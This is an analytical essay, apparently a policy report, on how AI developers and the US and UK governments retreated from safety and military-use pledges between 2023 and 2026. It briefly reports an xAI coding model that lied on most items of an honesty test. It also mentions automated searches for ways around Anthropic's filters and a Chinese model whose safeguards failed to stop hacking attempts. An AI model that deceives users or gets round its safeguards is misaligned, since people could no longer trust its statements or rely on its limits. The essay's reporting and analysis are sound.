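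The institute is not a neutral judge, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has a long record of advocacy and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, a French company that received an F, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers.

The companies' own texts support the finding about pause pledges fairly well, but the finding groups changes of very different sizes. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened their pledges without ending them, by adding competitor clauses to frameworks that had none. Meta's first framework already measured risk by what only its own model made possible, so that wording cannot be the retreat the reviewers meant.

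### Breaking, reinterpreting and rewriting a rule

The Midas Project has documented cases of companies breaking rules, reinterpreting them by claiming that, properly understood, they do not apply, and rewriting them to permit conduct they previously forbade. Companies and their critics may disagree about which of these happened in a given case.

In August 2025, six months late, xAI published a full framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to know are false. One week later it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher counts the release as ignoring the rule, and argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own. If the framework made no exception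 for coding models, she is right that xAI broke the rule, and xAI's explanation is an excuse. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which was just inside the limit at 49%.

In OpenAI's case, the dispute was over what its framework required. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

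Google's dispute was about facts as well as wording. Its framework called for new evaluations when an update materially increased performance. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think ran on the new model all along, but has not proved it.

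Anthropic rewrote its rule openly and explained why, so critics could respond to its reasons. Rewriting a rule can also be a reasonable response to a mistake. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. The change may have improved the tests, but it also meant that finishing three days after the three-month mark would no longer break the rule.

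Breaking a rule damages it less than reinterpreting or rewriting it, because the wording stays the same and critics can still hold the company to it. Reinterpretation is harder to challenge when nobody outside the company has authority to settle what the text means. Rewriting removes the standard altogether and can mislead people who track whether companies keep their promises, because a company that drops a demanding promise and keeps an easy one will have a better compliance record than before.

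Version 3.0 gets a mixed result on Barkett and colleagues' test for telling learning from drift. The rewrite came after new information about safety, which suggests learning, since Anthropic had found its thresholds harder to measure than it expected. But competition had also grown, and the new language was more permissive about pausing, both of which suggest drift.

The Midas Project also criticised Anthropic for splitting its promises between two documents. Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could rewrite it without changing what it had promised under the law.

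### A pause without a pledge

Anthropic has since moved its wording part of the way back toward a promise to pause. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4 of its policy, in July, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy did not cover. This is a statement of intention, and nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause strongly enough.

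Anthropic's new public safety goals have had some effect. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it paid to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced in October that Anthropic had met this goal almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

OpenAI's framework also kept some influence despite its competitor clause, since it led the company to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

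On November 30 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the company could wait longer if its progress was unsatisfactory in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay applied to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei had written in November that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

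*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The rise suggests that investors did not expect a short delay to ruin the company. But one day's trading is weak evidence of what a pause of several years would cost, which was Karnofsky's main worry.

The announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, so Anthropic may have acted partly to regain their approval. Its voluntary six-week delay resembled what it had once promised, which was to wait as long as necessary. If it releases the model in January before the safeguards are ready, critics can still object, but they can no longer cite a general promise to wait.

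## What happened to the refusal of military work?

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, Dario Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two limits on how the American military could use Claude. Anthropic kept them, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. Those two limits were what remained of a much broader refusal that began among Google's employees in 2018.

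### The protest at Google

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage, which could help the military choose targets. Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

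Diane Greene, who led Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting, but the protest grew. Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that about 4,000 employees signed the letter and a dozen people resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

The employees were norm entrepreneurs who used their own employer as a platform. They had leverage because few people could build such systems, and those who could had no trouble finding other jobs. VentureBeat's *Google should listen to its employees* quotes the signers' warning that Maven could "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". Academics who trained the next generation of engineers published a letter supporting the employees. The contract was tiny compared with Google's advertising revenue, so giving it up cost the company little.

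On June 7, 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Kelleher (2018) had reason to call the pledge vague in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Software that sorts drone images can have many purposes, and a company could argue that killing was not the principal one. Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter* that Google also said it would keep working with the military.

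The refusal did not spread to the whole industry. That autumn, Amazon and Microsoft said they would keep selling technology to the Pentagon. Google's employees changed their company's conduct but did not stop Maven, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm emerged but never reached a tipping point.

### Four companies change course

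Some newer AI developers adopted restrictions of their own. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google removed or loosened theirs, and Anthropic began selling to defence agencies.

| Company | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No harming others, for example to "develop or use weapons"; no general ban on military use | Simpler rules, and room for national security work that fits its mission |
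| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare" or espionage | The same ban, with an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors | Helping the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI |
| Anthropic, June to November 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Exceptions for selected government agencies, then sales to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon | Helping democratic governments use AI responsibly |
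| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights | Democracies should lead in AI |

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use without announcing it, and the public learned of the change from The Intercept, a news site. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones. Some OpenAI employees objected internally, but the company maintained that defensive work was consistent with its remaining rule on weapons.

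Meta's ban had a different weakness, which was that Meta had no control over model weights once people had downloaded them. Days before Meta changed its policy, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. The ban therefore mainly restrained those who chose to respect it, including American contractors.

Google's change was the largest in substance. An outsider could name a product that broke the pledge in the 2018 list, but the 2025 text calls for "appropriate" oversight, and Google itself decides what is appropriate. By Jurkovich's criteria, the company replaced a norm with something closer to a moral principle.

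Google's employees objected to military work again, but with much less success. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. The Maven letter had attracted roughly the same share of Google's workforce, though DeepMind may have employed more people who worried about how AI is used. This time Google kept the contracts. The month before the letter, it had fired about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with Israel. When it removed the weapons pledge in 2025, employees complained on internal message boards, without effect.

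Employees seem to have still objected to military work but had less leverage over their employers. Technology companies had laid off many workers since 2022, and an engineer who quit over military work had fewer places to go once rival developers accepted it too.

It is harder to say whether the companies influenced one another. Each reversal made the next look less unusual, but the war in Ukraine, competition with China and the prospect of large contracts affected all the companies at once. OpenAI acted a year before President Trump returned to office and turned federal policy away from AI safety. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

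### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already doing extensive defence work when its dispute with the Pentagon began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning the use of weapons that kill without a human decision.

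In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made such a clause mandatory in all the department's AI contracts, in a memorandum with the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to give up two of them.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic's main argument was that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law "was not written to address". The limit on unsupervised fighting could therefore expire as models improve, but better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

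Both limits relied on the Pentagon following the written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, so it would probably have learned of any violation from the press. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

The Pentagon also had complaints. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

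### The government's response

At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he also threatened the company with two contradictory measures. If Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs, and take Claude without the restrictions.

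Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying Anthropic could not accept the terms "in good conscience". The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on civilian work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Claude from all its systems within 180 days.

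Other officials did not act as if Anthropic were dangerous. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its restricted hacking model.

The penalties made refusal far more expensive than in 2018, when Google risked only a contract it could easily spare, and any executive deciding whether to copy Anthropic's limits would have noticed. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and cost it between half and all of its income from defence contractors and similar clients.

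### What other companies did

Hegseth had told Amodei that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised such concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems a few days before the deadline.

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its own models for classified work. Sam Altman said that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These terms sounded like Anthropic's two limits, but OpenAI's contract was worded to allow all lawful purposes, and it ruled out using the models to direct autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. If the Pentagon changed its policy, the limit might change with it. OpenAI also planned to rely on its own technical safeguards, which Anthropic's contractual limits did not include.

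Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked the following week. Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added more explicit language against surveilling Americans. His concession is some evidence that a norm still existed among the people whose opinion he cared about, including his employees. Some OpenAI employees joined Google employees in filing a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

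Most of the outside briefs in that case supported Anthropic, including those from retired officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. But people can support Anthropic in court without sharing its views on weapons. A trade association, for example, has good reason to oppose blacklisting a supplier over contract terms even if all its members would sign the Pentagon's clause.

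Hegseth challenged the norm's validity, because he denied that a supplier could restrict lawful military use at all. OpenAI publicly accepted both principles but disagreed with Anthropic about how to apply them.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation under a 2010 procurement law, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

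In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. The government's lawyers had dropped the argument that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

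Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and did not say that it had to accept Anthropic's limits. She also rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims, about the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation while the case went on. It weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that a department that distrusted Claude could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

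The two designations confused the public argument. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right about the designation that Lin's court had no power to review.

On September 25 the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, and that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 law and the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary to interpret key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

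On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors work on, but Lin's ruling stops it from enforcing Hegseth's wider boycott.

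### What a human decision leaves open

In 2018 Google's employees objected to software that interpreted images for people who chose targets. By 2026 Anthropic, the developer in the sharpest conflict with the Pentagon, permitted that and more. Apart from the limit on surveillance, the only part of the refusal that survived was a rule that a human must make the final decision to kill. The Pentagon publicly endorses a similar rule. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported the Pentagon's assurance that humans make the final decisions. The Pentagon's written policy is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike.

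The United States and Israel began a war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order, and the war showed how little the rule settles. Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the programme Google had left, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

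The deaths are much better established than the part AI played in them. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. We would expect him not to know, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether software proposed the school as a target, or what the person who approved the strike had seen.

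A mistake of this kind does not require AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers relied on outdated maps. But AI may change the pace of targeting. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a hundred officers shared the work equally, each would have nearly two and a half hours per target, while ten officers would have about 14 minutes. These numbers of officers are invented, and planners may have checked many of the targets weeks earlier. An army could follow the rule with either number of officers, because the rule covers only who decides, not how long they must take, how old the intelligence may be or whether they can check the software's output.

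Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, would not have prevented the strike if, as the Pentagon says, a human approved it. Google's original pledge might not have covered the strike either, if the company had classed Maven as software for analysing images.

### Who should set the limits?

One argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can review their actions, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael's account of the December meeting supports this argument to some extent, since a commander under attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone. Supporters of military AI also argue that authoritarian states will give their armies the best tools they can, and that democracies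 that don't may lose wars or fight them less precisely.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He claimed only that a company may decide what it sells and for which purposes. This claim is strongest when the limit concerns reliability, because Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails. An aircraft maker can likewise state a maximum safe speed without making military decisions.

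Surveillance is harder for a company to decide on, because the dispute is about what a government may do to its citizens, and a legislature would be a better judge of that. But when a contract allows "all lawful uses", its limits depend on how lawyers interpret the law, as the torture memos showed. A contract that names a forbidden use at least gives the company grounds to object.

When only one supplier keeps a limit, the customer can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal may have kept an unreliable model out of autonomous weapons, but it could not keep out a rival's. Still, it forced OpenAI to state limits in public and drew Congress into the argument. By late July, a defence bill contained language to stop the Pentagon from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such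 a law would make refusal less risky for the next company, but the Pentagon could still choose a supplier that accepts all its terms.

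## How did governments turn from safety pledges to speed?

The US government asked AI companies for more restraint in 2023, but in 2026 it tried to cut off Anthropic for restricting its model. Britain led the diplomacy on AI safety in 2023, and it too dropped much of the safety language in 2025. Both governments still kept testing models, and by the summer of 2026 the US government was intervening in model releases more forcefully than it had under President Biden.

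### What governments asked for in 2023

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required companies training the most powerful models to report their plans to the government and share their safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use to take Claude. Companies could still release a model without anyone's permission, even if it had done badly on the tests.

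Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They encouraged testing but set no standard for it, so by Jurkovich's criteria the declaration was closer to a principle than a norm.

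A smaller meeting on the second day produced a more specific agreement. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and a group of companies that included all five frontier developers agreed that new models need testing for dangerous abilities before and after deployment. China was not part of the agreement. Most of the companies, though not xAI, had already promised the White House in July to test their models, but governments now accepted a role in making sure outsiders did some of the testing. The companies also committed to letting a new British institute test frontier models before deployment, according to a government statement to the UK Parliament.

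Britain launched that body, the AI Safety Institute, at the summit, and the United States founded its own the same month. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India followed. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* describes Britain's institute as the only well-resourced one, though the spread looks like a cascade among governments. The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, MeriTalk notes, but neither it nor the British institute could block a release.

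### The reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Trump could end the reporting duty without asking Congress because Biden had created it by executive order.

Three weeks later France hosted the next major summit, in Paris, and called it the AI Action Summit. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* points out that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by then. The governments did not publicly check which companies had done so.

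Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech at the summit on February 11. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, though China signed. Britain gave its own reasons for refusing, although observers often treat the two refusals as one event. It said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

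RUSI's commentators thought Britain might have refused to sign the declaration to defend what it had begun at Bletchley, while Rachovitsa sees the refusal as part of a turn towards American priorities. The refusal alone is not enough to show which reading is right, because a government that cared about safety also had reason to dislike a declaration from a summit that had sidelined it.

Britain's next step gives more support to Rachovitsa's view. Later in February, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and one of its new tasks was to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its parent agency told partner scientists to remove "AI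 safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

### The reasons officials gave

American officials talked most about China, arguing that regulation would slow American companies and let Chinese ones catch up. This fear grew after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. But Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to revoke Biden's order, so R1 cannot be the reason Trump revoked it.

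Vance also argued that restrictions would unfairly benefit companies that were already ahead. When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. This worry is reasonable for rules that apply to everyone, since a large company can afford lawyers and testers that a startup cannot. It applies less to Biden's reporting duty, which covered only models that few startups could afford to train.

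*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes two further motives. Some Republicans thought "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy, partly because the term sometimes covered misinformation and diversity. The administration also resented European fines on American technology companies and saw international AI rules as more of the same.

In parts of Europe, the turn began before Trump returned to office. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, about 18 months after France itself had proposed extending the act to cover them. In between, ChatGPT had been released and a promising French AI company, Mistral, had been founded. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French minister, warned that compliance costs could "kill" the company.

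In 2025 the leaders of the G7 issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Some may have been following Washington, while others had already changed their minds. Governments that shift together may be responding to the same pressures rather than to each other. France, for example, had a national champion to protect regardless of who won the American election.

In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Vance was contesting the norm's validity, because he denied that safety should come first. If their account is right, his challenge should have weakened the norm more than a dispute over how to test models would have. It changed what officials would say in public much more than it changed what they did.

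### What survived the new names

By May 2026 the American institute, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were renegotiated and remained in place. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, so the number of companies with agreements rose from two to five after the word "safety" was removed from the institute's name. xAI had published no safety report when it released Grok 4 a year earlier. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can see what the underlying models can do.

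The institute also kept much of its expertise. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute's staff included some of the strongest technical people in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who was still its head of AI safety.

CAISI's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because he had worked at Anthropic. Axios reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the government suspended access to them in June, but Transformer found little sign that the test results affected the decision.

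The public also learned less from the tests. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open results help other researchers. CAISI and its British counterpart still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July, so the ban was either partial or temporary. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

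Britain's institute kept more of its role than CAISI did, and had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Renaming the British institute does not appear to have weakened its work on hacking and similar dangers, but Rachovitsa says it removed other subjects, such as discrimination and harm to individual users, from its public materials.

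International cooperation suffered too. The United States did not take part in the second and third joint testing exercises of the institutes' network, and other members rejected an American and British proposal to rename the network. The head of South Korea's institute said in response to the policy change that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

Testing before release therefore outlasted the language that had justified it, though it became narrower and less publicized. The companies cooperated, but not necessarily because they thought they should. The government was a large customer that could also cause them trouble, and by 2026 its treatment of Anthropic had shown that it was willing to.

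### The order that Trump pulled and then signed

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made officials reconsider. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order officials drafted was far milder. On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of major AI companies to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. It cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way.

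Most of the draft concerned the government's own defences against hacking. It also directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until late March, telephoned Trump on the morning of May 21. An official said Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory licensing, slow American companies and help China. Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead.

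The part Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg played is less certain. The Washington Post reported that they had helped persuade Trump, and Semafor gave a similar account from unnamed sources. But Musk said that he and Trump spoke only after Trump had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That timing would fit the denials if Trump decided early on Thursday. Both executives had reason to play down their influence because the order might have affected their companies, and White House staff had reason to blame outsiders.

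Large developers were reportedly on both sides of the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor's source. This split makes the argument about incumbents harder to apply.

Sacks had also said that month that government approval before release would be "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. He was using Anthropic's voluntary restraint as an argument against a formal rule. Supporters of the rule could answer that a company can end its restraint whenever it likes, as Anthropic had done with its pause pledge.

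Trump signed a nearly identical version of the order on June 2, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. Early reports had described the order as dead or indefinitely delayed. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) identifies a shorter review period as one change in the signed version.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Draft pulled in May 2026 | Order signed in June 2026 |
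|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' part | Compulsory reports on training and safety tests | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access to models before release | Not required | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Compulsory licensing | None | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Main concern | A broad range of risks | Hacking | Hacking |

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) counts the 30 days back from the date a developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked.

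Sacks fits Bloomfield's description of a norm antipreneur because he was defending the existing arrangement against a new rule. He had the advantage Bloomfield would expect, since he needed to persuade only the person whose signature was required. Even so, he won a delay of less than two weeks. He may not have been responsible for the shorter review, because technology companies had separately pushed for 14 days, and CSIS interprets 30 days as a compromise between factions in the government.

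Those who favored testing could point to political support as well as Mythos. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing compulsory. According to CSIS, polls also showed that most Americans wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if that hindered innovation somewhat.

### Control without a settled rule

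After the cancellation, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without an orderly process, the government would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. It improvised even with the order in place. The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary scheme, but on June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, the administration had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

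Companies that had welcomed Trump's hands-off approach now complained that they could not tell what the rules were. Some in the industry even wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Saif Khan, who had advised Biden on technology, called the new approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed. As a former Biden official, Khan was hardly neutral, but trade groups also asked for a formal process.

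The government was meanwhile demanding fewer limits on its own use of AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a June 5 directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. The administration would not have suspended Fable 5 if it had wanted only speed. Its actions that month are easier to explain if it wanted to decide for itself who could use powerful models, and for what.

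Officials finished the voluntary scheme by August 3 but did not disclose its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a company was complying. Secrecy may still be sensible for tests of hacking ability, since the details could help attackers.

### Europe and China

The European Union kept its AI rules when the United States dropped its own. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report serious incidents. But European governments became less enthusiastic about regulating AI. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in introducing the act's remaining rules. Still, no single leader could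 revoke the act in a day the way Trump had revoked Biden's order.

China never adopted the hands-off approach that American officials said they needed to compete with it. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment deals largely with political content, so it is weak evidence of how China treats the dangers discussed at Bletchley. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, they found that its safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking.

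## Did the 2026 calls to slow down create a new norm?

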